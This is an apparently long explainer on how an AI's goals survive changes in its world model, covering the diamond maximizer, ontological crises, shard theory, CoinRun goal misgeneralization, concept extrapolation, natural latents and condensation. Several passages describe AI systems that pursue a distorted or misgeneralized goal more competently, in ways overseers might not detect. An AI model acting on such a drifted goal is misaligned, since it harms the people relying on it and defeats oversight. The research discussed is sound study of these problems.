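Writers on Arbital, a website where the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published many explanations of the subject, used an example to test whether goals are hard to translate only because human values are vague. The task is to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power.

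Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the goal exactly. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The program's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, measured as a Minkowskian interval, which in relativity is the time that passes for the atom itself.

Even so, nobody knew how to write the program. *Ontology identification*, another Arbital article, uses AIXI to explain why. AIXI predicts its inputs by considering every possible computer program that might generate them. The best of these programs may well contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but the model could be in any format, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it.

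Suppose the programmers instead build in a format, in which the number 6 marks a carbon atom and a list after it gives the atoms it has bonds to. The utility function can then count the sixes that have four sixes in their lists. This works until the agent learns nuclear physics and starts to represent atoms as collections of protons, neutrons and electrons. Common sense says that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. The article calls this step utility rebinding, and its writers had no formula for it. (De Blanc's map is arguably such a formula, for worlds with a handful of states.)

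Carbon-14 shows that rebinding involves more than finding the right formula. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the old goal doesn't specify whether it counts. Arbital's exact definition settles this by allowing any number of neutrons, but only because its writers already knew about isotopes. They also knew about relativity, so they specified which observer's time to count. An equally careful chemist in 1890 would have had no reason to settle either point. A definition can therefore be exact in its writer's ontology and still have gaps in a later one.

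The article makes the same point about people. Someone who thinks of persons as indivisible things will seldom need to ask whether a chimpanzee is one. Someone who thinks of a person as an arrangement of brain regions and abilities has to decide which of these matter, because chimpanzees have some and lack others. Even if the facts about chimpanzees are clear, they don't settle which ones matter, so redefining "person" in terms of parts is a moral decision.

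### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He thinks they should value the moving particles exactly as they valued warmth, because that is what warmth turned out to be, rather than conclude that warmth does not exist and despair. More generally, he proposes that when one thing turns out to consist of another, the second should by default inherit the first's role in a person's values.

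Yudkowsky presents this as a recommendation and concedes that logic alone cannot establish it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth and an agent that cares about particle motion are both consistent, and neither has any reason to become the other. His argument is for someone who is still confused and presumably does not want to end up indifferent to everything that exists.

The default works well when the new thing takes over the whole role of the old one, as particle motion does for heat. Yudkowsky admits it is less clear what to do if people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single kind of warmth. They might decide that there are two valuable kinds, or change their minds about one of them.

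Yudkowsky also makes an exception for values that rest on a mistaken theory. Suppose someone believed that caloric fluid itself was what made warmth good. The nearest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be silly to start valuing that. Yudkowsky would have this person go back to the feeling of warmth, which came before the theory, and work out what it corresponds to in the real world. He would do the same for someone who believed that things are good because God commands them.

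But it is hard to say how far back to go. Yudkowsky notes that the belief that all thinking beings have rights is also a theory, and that people came to it partly because they believed God had created all souls equal. Anyone who discarded every value that came partly from a mistake would lose that one. Yudkowsky lists several rules for deciding which theories to keep but does not choose among them.

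Going back also requires something older than one's theories, such as the feelings people have. An AI system has no obvious counterpart, except perhaps the examples from which it learned the goal.

### How badly a translation can fail

Armstrong ranks failed translations by how dangerous they would be. He sees no danger in an agent that finds the whole world incomprehensible, but he thinks this outcome very unlikely, since the agent probably reached its new world model through successful reasoning. If the new utility function is scrambled, he rates the danger as low when no action can affect its value and very high when the agent's actions can, though people might then notice how bizarre the goal had become. He gives his worst rating to a utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard to detect. With only a little noise, some safety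 precautions in the original goal might still work.

He illustrates the problem with an agent that maximizes pleasure over time and then learns from relativity that a moving person's clock runs slow. If the agent measures time by clocks on Earth, a traveler's happy hour lasts longer, so it might send happy people off at nearly the speed of light. If it measures time by the travelers' own clocks, it might forbid them to move.

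Commenters thought the mild ratings were too mild. One pointed out that an agent whose overall goal has collapsed still has working parts, such as the part that manages its memory, and that these might keep running without a goal to direct them. Another thought that an agent with almost no influence over its utility would still have reason to gather resources, in case it found a way to gain more influence.

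Another comment questioned whether the crisis would happen at all. The designers of Armstrong's agent wrote its goal and its range of hypotheses in the same terms, so the commenter argued that it could never abandon those terms. When it met strange evidence, it would either grow increasingly confused or find an explanation in the old terms, and its utility function would apply as before. The commenter added that the function might no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended.

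The Arbital article on ontology identification describes an agent of this kind. It considers only universes made of classical atoms, and its goal is to maximize diamond. In the real, quantum world, its simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. It will therefore try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. It behaves exactly like an agent that places no value on real diamonds, which are made of quarks.

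The commenter is right that the goal stays defined when the agent keeps its old ontology, but the designers are no better off. In de Blanc's kind of crisis, the goal becomes undefined, and someone might notice this and fix it. An agent that keeps its old ontology gives no such warning, because its goal is still defined.

### Goals that a system learns

The commenter's argument depends on designers having stated a system's concepts and goals in one fixed language, so it does not carry over to neural networks. Nobody writes out a list of hypotheses for a neural network. Training produces its concepts and whatever goals it has, and further training can change either, even though its inputs and outputs stay fixed and could in that sense be called a fixed ontology. The argument applies even less to a successor trained from scratch, which never had the old ontology.

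Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how a learned goal might stay tied to what the trainers intended. The system first learns about the world from a large amount of data, and forms a concept of diamond in the process. Trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects. Its understanding of the world keeps growing, but each reward strengthens whichever concept led to the successful decision. Turner argues that this gives the diamond concept "job security", because more alien concepts never get to replace it in the system's decisions. The trainers don't have to define a diamond, since the system steers toward things that resemble typical diamonds.

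In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares objects that he expects this training to produce a cluster of diamond-related goals, such as liking things that glitter or wanting to be near a diamond, and he doubts that real diamonds would be the best way to satisfy them all. Turner agrees that the diamond goal may fail to form properly, but sees this as a research problem rather than a fatal flaw. He also leaves open what happens if the system first believes it is a robot and then learns that it is a program spread across a server farm. It would then be unclear what being near a diamond means.

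Experiments with the simple video game CoinRun bear on the disagreement between Soares and Turner. The player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is normally at the right end of the level. Several groups have trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agents ran to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin, which looks like a small version of Soares's worry. But when the training levels placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth, the agents learned to find it anywhere in the level. This modest variety was enough, as Turner might have hoped, though the trainers had to know in advance to separate the coin from the end of the level.

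In these experiments, the physics stayed the same and only the coin moved. The goal had been ambiguous from the beginning, as "the third square" was in the corridor, and the new levels exposed the ambiguity. Greater ability does not protect against this problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system plans with a biased model of what is rewarding, improving its model of the world could make matters worse, because the system would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

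### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong has tried to build the missing translation step into the AI system itself. He calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering" and the extension of those concepts past the breakdown "concept extrapolation". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he treats such changes as a matter of degree, ranging from a car in a new color to a revolution in physics. An old concept sometimes corresponds to a single new one, but temperature corresponds to at least two, the quantity physicists use and the feeling of being hot.

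Armstrong's method is to have the system work out the possible interpretations of its old goal, then choose among them or ask which is intended. Suppose a system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The faces and words always match, so it cannot tell which matters until it meets a smiling face marked "sad". A picture has hundreds of features that might in principle vary separately like this. He proposes that new data without any labels can still show which ones do, and so which interpretations are worth considering.

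*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests this on the coin game. An ordinary agent, trained with the coin always at the right end, got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels where its position was random, barely more than the 55.50 percent achieved by always moving right. The new agent explored 50 of the altered levels without receiving any reward and produced two hypotheses about the goal, reaching the right end or reaching the coin. When it pursued an average of the two, it got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. When a person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin hypothesis, the figure rose to 71.70 percent.

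A single bit of human feedback made an impressive difference. But the method is proprietary, and the researchers do not report how well an agent does if it trains on randomly placed coins from the start. It is therefore hard to say how much of the remaining 28 percent comes from misunderstanding the goal and how much from falling into lava. The game is also an easy test for the method, because it has two plausible goals and a person can tell them apart at a glance.

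The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder case. Suppose someone wants a high bank balance. Everything they have done so far also fits the goal of having a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, no compromise would satisfy both interpretations. Armstrong replied that the system should ignore a sudden reversal unless the person's behavior gives some evidence of it, much as scientists ignore contrived hypotheses. That seems right for the bank balance, but it would not have helped in the corridor, where "one step from the right end" and "two steps from the left end" are equally natural readings of the old goal.

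For cases like that, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture of the interpretations. If each one gives diminishing returns, a system can usually satisfy all of them fairly well at once, just as people value both art and human lives without deciding how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth. He concedes that this fails when the interpretations directly oppose each other. He also has a mathematical framework for splintering, but says it is so general that one can easily construct examples where extrapolation works and others where it is hopeless. He expects to learn more from experiments.

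The remaining option is to ask people, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that deploying AI changes what value words mean, so "helpfulness" becomes a different concept in a world full of AI-generated misinformation. It concludes that collecting new human preferences does not solve the problem, because people express them in the old vocabulary. That conclusion is too strong, since people do revise their vocabulary when their world changes, as physicians did with "death". But they may take decades, and a system that asks in the meantime will get answers in the old terms.

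Asking a person also depends on concepts that can splinter. The Arbital article notes that an agent whose instructions describe its programmers as made of carbon atoms might, after learning quantum physics, no longer be sure where to find them. The person also has to understand the question. This was easy in CoinRun, where the choice was between a picture of a coin and a picture of a wall. But if the possible translations of "harm" differ only in terms that a successor uses and people do not, somebody first has to explain the successor's knowledge to its human overseers, which may be as hard as translating the goal.

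## Theorems on which concepts any good model must contain

De Blanc's program had to search for a translation between two models, with no guarantee beforehand that a good one existed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell prove theorems that guarantee a good translation for certain concepts and identify those concepts.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who can stand here for generation 0 and a successor. Both predict two parts of the world, the observables X₁ and X₂, and they agree on the probability of every combination of the two. They may disagree about everything else. Each agent's model also has a latent variable, a quantity that helps explain the observations but that the agent does not observe directly. Latent variables formally represent concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two models can make all the same predictions with quite different internal structures,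 so Bob's good predictions do not show that he has anything like Alice's latent.

Wentworth and Lorell ask what Alice could check about her own latent, without seeing Bob's, that would make hers a function of his. Anyone who knew the state of Bob's latent could then work out the state of Alice's, and changing from her latent to his would be a harmless refinement, like learning that trees consist of cells.

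### Mediation and redundancy

A latent mediates between two observables if it accounts for all the dependence between them. For example, if a die may be loaded, the early rolls help predict the later ones, because a run of sixes suggests that the die favors six. But someone who already knew the exact bias would learn nothing about the later rolls from the early ones, so the bias mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, which is roughly what people want from an explanation.

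A latent is redundant if each observable alone is enough to determine its state. For example, in a photograph, almost any small patch of a bicycle's frame shows the bicycle's color.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature is redundant because any chunk containing many molecules gives a very precise estimate of it. It is also a mediator because, given the temperature, the molecules in distant chunks are nearly independent. Many latents meet only one condition. A constant, for example, is redundant because it can be worked out from any part of the system, but it explains none of the correlation between parts.

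Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) has an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. If it picks animals, each word of a text is "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, and if it picks tools, each word is "hammer" or "saw". For a text of two words, the probabilities are:

| First word | cat | dog | hammer | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
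| dog | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The topic is a natural latent because either word alone reveals it and the two words are independent within a topic. Exact natural latents always have this structure, in which the possibilities fall into separate blocks, the observables are independent within each block, and the latent is the block's label.

### A mediator determines anything redundant

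The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. If Bob's latent mediates between the two words, then the words vary independently when his latent is fixed at a particular state. If Alice's latent is redundant over the words, she can work it out from either word alone, and the two answers always match. But quantities that vary independently can always match only if both are constant, just as two separate coins will eventually disagree unless both always land the same way up. So for each state of Bob's latent, Alice's has only one possible state, which makes hers a function of his.

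Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so the errors matter. The mediation error is the number of bits of information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once the latent is known. (It is also a KL divergence, between the real distribution and one in which the latent explains everything.) The redundancy error for an observable is the entropy left in the latent after someone has seen that observable. The entropy left in Alice's latent, given Bob's, is then at most

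Bob's mediation error + Alice's redundancy error for X₁ + Alice's redundancy error for X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The winning side is nearly redundant because either batch usually reveals it, and the batches have different winners less than 2 percent of the time.

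The redundancy error comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so there is real doubt about which side wins the other batch only if the bias is that close to one half. This happens about 6 percent of the time and leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty, which suggests an error of about 0.06 bits. The exact figure is 0.058. This error counts once for each batch, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits.

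The guarantee is a little loose. Carol determined the winner from her first batch, so her redundancy error for that batch is zero, and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits. Someone who knew the coin's bias and had to guess the winner of 1,000 flips would be wrong a little over 1 percent of the time. Longer batches would shrink all these numbers, and four times as many flips would roughly halve them.

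The proven error also depends on how one divides up the observations, because it grows with the number of observables. For 1,000 rolls of a die, treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another gives a much better guarantee than treating each roll as a separate observable.

### The guarantee, and why nothing else gives it

A natural latent is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption. So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, and she knows this without knowing anything else about Bob.

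The converse also holds. Suppose Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, which is a mediator because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. So Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂. That makes it redundant, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural. Natural latents are therefore the only mediators guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent.

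A system that predicts the second word of a text directly from the first is using X₁ as a latent. Suppose the coin now picks between animals, which are "cat" or "crane", and tools, which are "hammer" or "crane". Alice still explains the words by their topic, and the topic still mediates perfectly. Bob uses the first word as his latent. Half of the time that word is "crane", which gives no information about the topic. The two agents agree on every probability, and Alice's concept is sensible, but Bob doesn't have it.

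The requirement is strict because it covers every latent Bob could use. If Alice knew something about how Bob forms concepts, she could rule out some of those latents, and more of her own concepts might then be safe. Wentworth and Lorell claim that only natural latents suffice "absent further constraints" on Bob.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction, so Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's does not. If his is natural as well, each is a function of the other, and they are the same concept under different labels.

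For the inductive argument, the most useful feature of the theorem is that its errors don't pile up. In de Blanc's corridor, a goal lost a little at every translation and blurred badly after ten round trips. Here the bound compares generation 0's latent with generation 5's directly, and it is no worse for the generations in between. Generation 5 only has to agree with generation 0 about X₁ and X₂ and explain the dependence between them. (Whether a much better predictor would agree with generation 0 is a separate matter.)

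The corridor also shows that which latents are natural depends on the choice of observables. Suppose the agent looks around twice without moving. Which end of the corridor it is at, if either, is a natural latent over the two glances, because each glance reveals it and the glances are otherwise independent. "The third square" is not natural, since a glance from there shows only that the agent is at neither end. If the observables are instead the walk that brought the agent from the left end and the walk that will take it to the right end, either walk reveals the number of the square, so the number becomes natural. But the four-square and five-square models disagree about the total length of the two walks, and the theorem covers only agents who agree. This matches the result of de Blanc's program.

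The theorem may also explain why temperature outlived caloric. Thermometers at opposite ends of a gas at equilibrium give the same reading, and any later theory that explained this agreement had to contain something that determines the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell think scientists could use the theorem as a test. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its concept is a natural latent over them, the concept should carry over into any future theory that also explains how the two parts are related.

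The concept carries over in the sense that someone could extract it from the successor's model. The theorem shows that the translating function exists, but not how to find it. It also doesn't show that the successor's goals refer to the concept. A successor might have a latent that accurately represents whether a patient agreed freely, yet still release the patient's records based on a signature alone.

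### Where natural latents exist, and where they don't

Often no natural latent exists. In the version with cranes, one ambiguous word joins the two blocks of the table into one, so the only quantity that each word fully determines is a constant. A constant explains none of the 0.25 bits of information that the words carry about each other. Wentworth and Lorell write that the interesting cases usually involve approximate natural latents, as with the gas.

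They also expect to find natural latents where some facts change much more slowly than others. Suppose a marble is in a box with two compartments separated by a high wall, and someone shakes the box for a minute. The marble's exact starting position is useless for predicting its exact final position, except that the marble will almost certainly be in the same compartment. So the compartment is an approximate natural latent over the two moments.

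Any two observables have an approximate natural latent if the allowed error is large enough. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), describe fallbacks that work for any pair. A latent that never varies is perfectly redundant, and its only error is the information the observables share. A latent that copies X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is the uncertainty that remains about X₁ after seeing X₂. A natural latent is interesting only when it has less error than these fallbacks, and it can have far less. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of 200 random bits that have the same first 100 bits and are otherwise unrelated. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, while each fallback has an error of 100 bits.

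Wentworth and Lorell also argue that minds will tend to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains the same information and perhaps more. A system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow internal channel therefore has reason to pass along only the natural latent. A natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other one, so a system that must cope with losing some of its inputs has reason to keep track of it. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove anything about what training produces. It is still the closest their work comes to an argument for the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, because the theorems concern what a model must contain, not what it is likely to use.

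### Concepts with noise in them

The exact bias of a die doesn't fit the definition well, because the definition requires the rolls to determine the bias exactly, and five hundred rolls give a good estimate but leave the third decimal place uncertain. A looser definition allows for this. A stochastic natural latent must still mediate, but the redundancy condition is only that once one observable is known, the other adds no information about the latent. Under the stricter definition, each observable determines the latent completely, and Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent deterministic.

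A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an everyday example. (The symbol ∃ means "there exists".) On a cold morning your mirror may fog up and you may have goose pimples. Suppose both happen at about the same temperatures. Then anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing about your skin from the mirror, and anyone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from your skin. Temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent over the mirror and your skin, even though you can't tell from either one whether it is 4 degrees or 6.

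The full guarantee doesn't extend to stochastic latents. For example, a latent could combine the topic of the two-word text with the result of a coin flip that nobody ever sees. This combination still meets the looser definition, but no other agent's latent could determine the result of the flip. Wentworth and Lorell wrote an earlier version of their paper using stochastic latents and thought it mediocre because every result needed an awkward caveat.

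We would lose nothing by using the strict definition if every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic one close to it. In the mirror example, that would be the coarser variable "cold enough for fog, or not", which you can tell from either the mirror or your skin. When the conditions hold exactly, it's easy to show that the label of the block is always such a latent. The approximate case is harder. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent exists with a small error, a deterministic one exists whose error is at most some fixed multiple of that error. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* described a latent written as a string of bits, in which the first bit carried nearly all the useful information and the later ones were mostly random. Keeping only the first bit gave a deterministic latent that was almost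 as good.

In August 2025 they announced their own proof, with a multiple of 9. It first replaced the original latent with one drawn at random from what a single observable suggests, as if you looked at the mirror and picked a temperature that fit. It then improved the new latent until no error could shrink without another growing, and showed that the overlapping states of the result could be merged into a deterministic latent without loss. Two weeks later they published *Natural Latents*, which uses the strict definition.

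Harwood and Gillen had been about to try for the bounty themselves but decided to study the proof instead. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in its random redrawing step. With Lorell's help they strengthened their counterexamples until it was clear that the errors from this step could grow without limit. The theorems in *Natural Latents* don't depend on that proof, so they were unaffected. But Wentworth and Lorell could no longer be sure that the strict definition left out nothing important.

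Harwood and Gillen then looked for a counterexample to the conjecture itself. For observables with two possible states each, they used a computer to find the best stochastic and deterministic latents and compared their errors. The deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic error, and the largest ratio in a long search with three states each was about 1.79. They came close to a proof for the simplest family of cases but had no good ideas for a general proof, which they guessed an automated theorem prover might find within a year or two.

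Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a proof that he had produced in about a month of work with AI models in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers any two observables with finitely many states, and the multiple is 1,771. One worry about such proofs is that the AI may prove a slightly different statement from the intended one. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared, and used Lorell's proof to establish that version too.

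The multiple determines how large the deterministic latent's error could be, given the stochastic latent's error. Suppose someone finds a stochastic natural latent whose mediation and redundancy errors add up to 0.001 bits. With a multiple of 1,771, there must be a deterministic latent whose errors add up to at most 1.77 bits. That bound is uninformative for two yes-or-no observables, since a latent that never varies already has an error of at most one bit. With a multiple of 2, the bound would be 0.002 bits, and the deterministic latent would be nearly as good as the stochastic one.

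With the help of AI models, people following the work quickly reduced the multiple to 698 and then to 96. Others proved that it cannot be lower than about 1.95, slightly above the value numerical searches had suggested, and extended the result to more than two observables, with a multiple that depends on how many there are. A tidier version of the conjecture, which required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and allowed only its redundancy errors to be larger, turned out to be false. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample in which X₂ is a noisy copy of a coin flip X₁, and the latent very occasionally reveals X₁ and is otherwise blank. This latent removes a little of the dependence between X₁ and X₂ and adds very little redundancy error. A deterministic latent must either leave all of the dependence in place or incur the full redundancy error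 of removing it.

One of the people who lowered the bounds remarked that the problem probably isn't very important for the wider theory. That is partly right, since nobody doubted the conjecture much by then. But the proof does show that when an older system's concept is slightly noisy, a successor is sure to share a coarser concept, such as "cold enough for fog" in place of the temperature. A value is therefore safe if it depends on the coarse distinction, but not if it depends on the exact number.

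### Condensation

The theory of natural latents treats concepts one at a time, but people's concepts form families, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, set out in a 2025 paper, addresses the whole arrangement of concepts at once.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) uses an information desk as an example. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions together, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total length of the notebooks fetched, regardless of how much is stored. A notebook on differential equations should have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because if each subject's notebooks had their own copy of the material, a clerk would fetch the same pages twice whenever a visitor asked about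 both.

In the theory itself, the notebooks are latents, and each latent belongs to the set of observations that it contributes to. A text of three words has seven such sets (each word, each pair and all three), and most of them may be empty. The latents that contribute to a word must be enough to rebuild it. A question is also a set of words, and its conditioned score is the cost in bits of fetching every latent that contributes to any of them:

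score(question) = sum of H(latent | the more general latents above it), over all latents that contribute to the question

Here H is entropy, and one latent lies above another if its set strictly contains the other's. The formula counts only what a latent adds to the ones above it, because a clerk who fetches a notebook also fetches every more general one. No arrangement can score lower than the entropy of the words a question asks about. If an arrangement reaches that minimum for every possible question, Eisenstat calls it a perfect condensation.

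Kirchner's example works well here with three words. The topic accounts for one bit and the choice of each word within the topic for one more, which makes four bits in all. One can file each word whole under its own set, or file the topic under all three words and the remaining bits separately. Or one can misfile the topic under words 2 and 3 only, in which case word 1 has to be stored whole. The costs in bits are:

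| Question | Minimum | Whole words | Topic under all three | Topic under 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement that treats the topic as a fact about all three words reaches the minimum for every question. The others fetch the same information more than once for some questions, which the table identifies.

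Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observations must agree in the following sense. For any set of observations, the latents assigned to that set and to all larger sets containing it in one model are together a function of the corresponding latents in the other model, and vice versa.

The agreement has to cover the bundle because single latents need not match, even between perfect models. Suppose Alice and Bob both file the topic under all three words, and each files one further bit for each word. Alice's bit is 0 for "cat" and "hammer" and 1 for "dog" and "saw". Bob's bit is the same for animals but reversed for tools, so "hammer" is 1 and "saw" is 0. Both models are perfect, yet Alice's bit for a word matches Bob's half of the time, so neither bit alone gives any information about the other. Given the topic, each bit determines the other.

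So a specific concept may be impossible to translate alone but translate perfectly together with the general concepts it builds on. If consent were such a concept, an overseer who compared an AI's and its successor's representations of consent in isolation could find no relation between them and wrongly conclude that the successor had lost the concept.

Natural latents are a special case. Given a natural latent over some observations, one can file the latent under all of them and each whole observation under its own set. The score of any question is then the entropy of the latent plus the entropy of each observation in the question, given the latent. Because the latent mediates between the observations, this sum equals the joint entropy of the latent and those observations. Because the latent is redundant, those observations determine it, so the joint entropy equals the entropy of the observations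 alone. That is the minimum possible score, so the condensation is perfect. Nothing lies above the natural latent, so its bundle contains only itself, and Eisenstat's theorem reduces to Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents over the same observables are functions of each other. Conversely, for any two observations in a perfect condensation, the latents that contribute to both form a natural latent over the pair.

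### When models only nearly agree

Perfect condensation requires that every latent can be read off from any single observation it contributes to, which is impossible for some data. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third observation records whether they matched, any two of the three observations are independent, so no latent that varies can be read off from both. The only latents left are the three separate results, which take three bits to retrieve, although two bits determine everything. Demski notes that some data don't have even an approximately perfect condensation.

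Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect models. Two such models may store the same information in neighboring places, so the theorem compares a bundle in one model with a slightly different region of the other. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), he gives conditions under which this comparison yields a clean result. Few latents should contribute to each observation, and any reasonably large share of a latent's observations should be enough to recover it. The latents should also fully explain the observations, and the sets of observations belonging to different latents should differ by more than a few members.

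If two models meet all of these conditions, their latents match one to one, apart from small errors. If only one model has well-separated latents, each of its latents matches a group of the other model's latents. If neither model does, each latent in one is still a function of a few latents in the other.

His example of a clean case is a collection of loaded dice. Each observation is, say, the total of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The latents are the dice's biases. As long as no two dice contribute to almost the same set of observations, two good models will both contain those biases.

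He also gives cases where equally good models can use different concepts. Someone looking at a tree might have one concept for its overall position and shape and another for the shape of a branch. If the tree is far bigger than any branch, the two concepts separate cleanly. If its parts come in every size from trunk to twig, good models may draw the line between them in different places. A simpler example is a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right at each toss of a coin. One good model tracks the marker's position at certain moments and treats what happens between them as detail, while another does the same with different moments. Neither model is better, and their latents don't match one to one, but each latent in one model can be estimated fairly well from a few latents in the other.

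Value-relevant concepts look more like the branches than the dice. Pressure, understanding and agreement shade into one another, and two systems might draw the boundaries between them differently while both model people well. Eisenstat's weaker result offers some comfort in that case. A successor would have no single concept equal to the old concept of consent, but it would have several that together determined it, so a translation would exist but be harder to find.

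Demski has doubts about the theory as an account of how minds work. It penalizes fetching information but ignores the computation needed to use it. The results also depend heavily on the rule that visitors ask several questions at once and clerks fetch everything with a matching tag, which seems artificial to him. Eisenstat describes his own examples as somewhat artificial and hopes for ones that resemble the world more closely.

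The theory also gives no method for finding a good condensation. Kirchner tried to get one from small neural networks by extracting features from their internal activity, working out which words each feature was about, and computing the score. Sparse autoencoders, a common extraction method that looks for rarely active features, got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score on artificial data with known concepts. They also beat a simpler method, principal component analysis, on the openings of children's stories. But principal component analysis did clearly better when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, because the sparse autoencoder split that choice into dozens of yes-or-no features. Kirchner concludes that the score measures how well a method's assumptions fit the shape of the concepts in the data. He didn't test whether two networks with good scores find the same concepts,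 but suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they agree.

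## Whether the theorems reach better-predicting successors and human values

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem lets us compare generation 0 directly with any later generation. Given the successor's latent, the remaining uncertainty about generation 0's concept is at most the successor's mediation error plus generation 0's redundancy error for each of the two observables. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss chains of AI systems, but applying their result to them is a short inference, because the second agent in the theorem can be any agent that meets the conditions.

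If people could compare only neighboring generations, and each generation's latent left 0.05 bits of doubt about the one before it, the doubts could add up to a whole bit after twenty generations, which is the most a yes-or-no concept can hold. With a direct comparison to generation 0, if the successor's mediation error and generation 0's two redundancy errors are 0.02 bits each, the limit on doubt is 0.06 bits, whether the successor is generation 1 or generation 20. For a yes-or-no concept, this means that someone who works out the old concept from the new latent will be wrong in at most 3 percent of cases.

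That figure is an average, however, and the mistakes can all occur in the same kind of case. Suppose the AI system at the hospital archive has each patient's signature on the consent form and her account, a month later, of whether she agreed. By either measure half of the patients consented, and the measures disagree for one patient in a hundred, equally often in each direction. Generation 0's concept of consent follows the later account, and generation 1's follows the signature. The signature mediates perfectly, as any single observable does, and leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the account. By the theorem's standard these are nearly the same concept, yet they differ on the sedated patients, who most need the consent rule.

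### When the successor predicts better

The theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the two observables. But people want a more capable successor largely because it predicts better than the old system, which means predicting differently.

The assumption is milder than it sounds, because a successor can know far more chemistry than generation 0 and still agree with it about how signatures relate to later accounts. Small disagreements about the two observables also add little error. A lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix implies that if the successor's latent mediates exactly in its own model, its mediation error under generation 0's probabilities is at most the KL divergence of the successor's predictions from generation 0's. Suppose generation 0 was certain that the signature and the later account always agree, and the successor knows that they disagree one time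 in a hundred. The divergence is about 0.015 bits, so the old concept appears to translate almost perfectly.

But this average uses generation 0's probabilities, which give no weight to cases where the signature and the account disagree. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover those cases, though the successor will sometimes face them. Wentworth and Lorell's test for scientific concepts has the same limit. Newton's theory predicts the paths of moons and cannonballs very well, so a Newtonian concept that is natural over those observations must be recoverable from general relativity. That guarantee doesn't extend to what happens near a black hole. Likewise, the old concept of death was reliable until ventilators allowed hearts to keep beating after brains had stopped.

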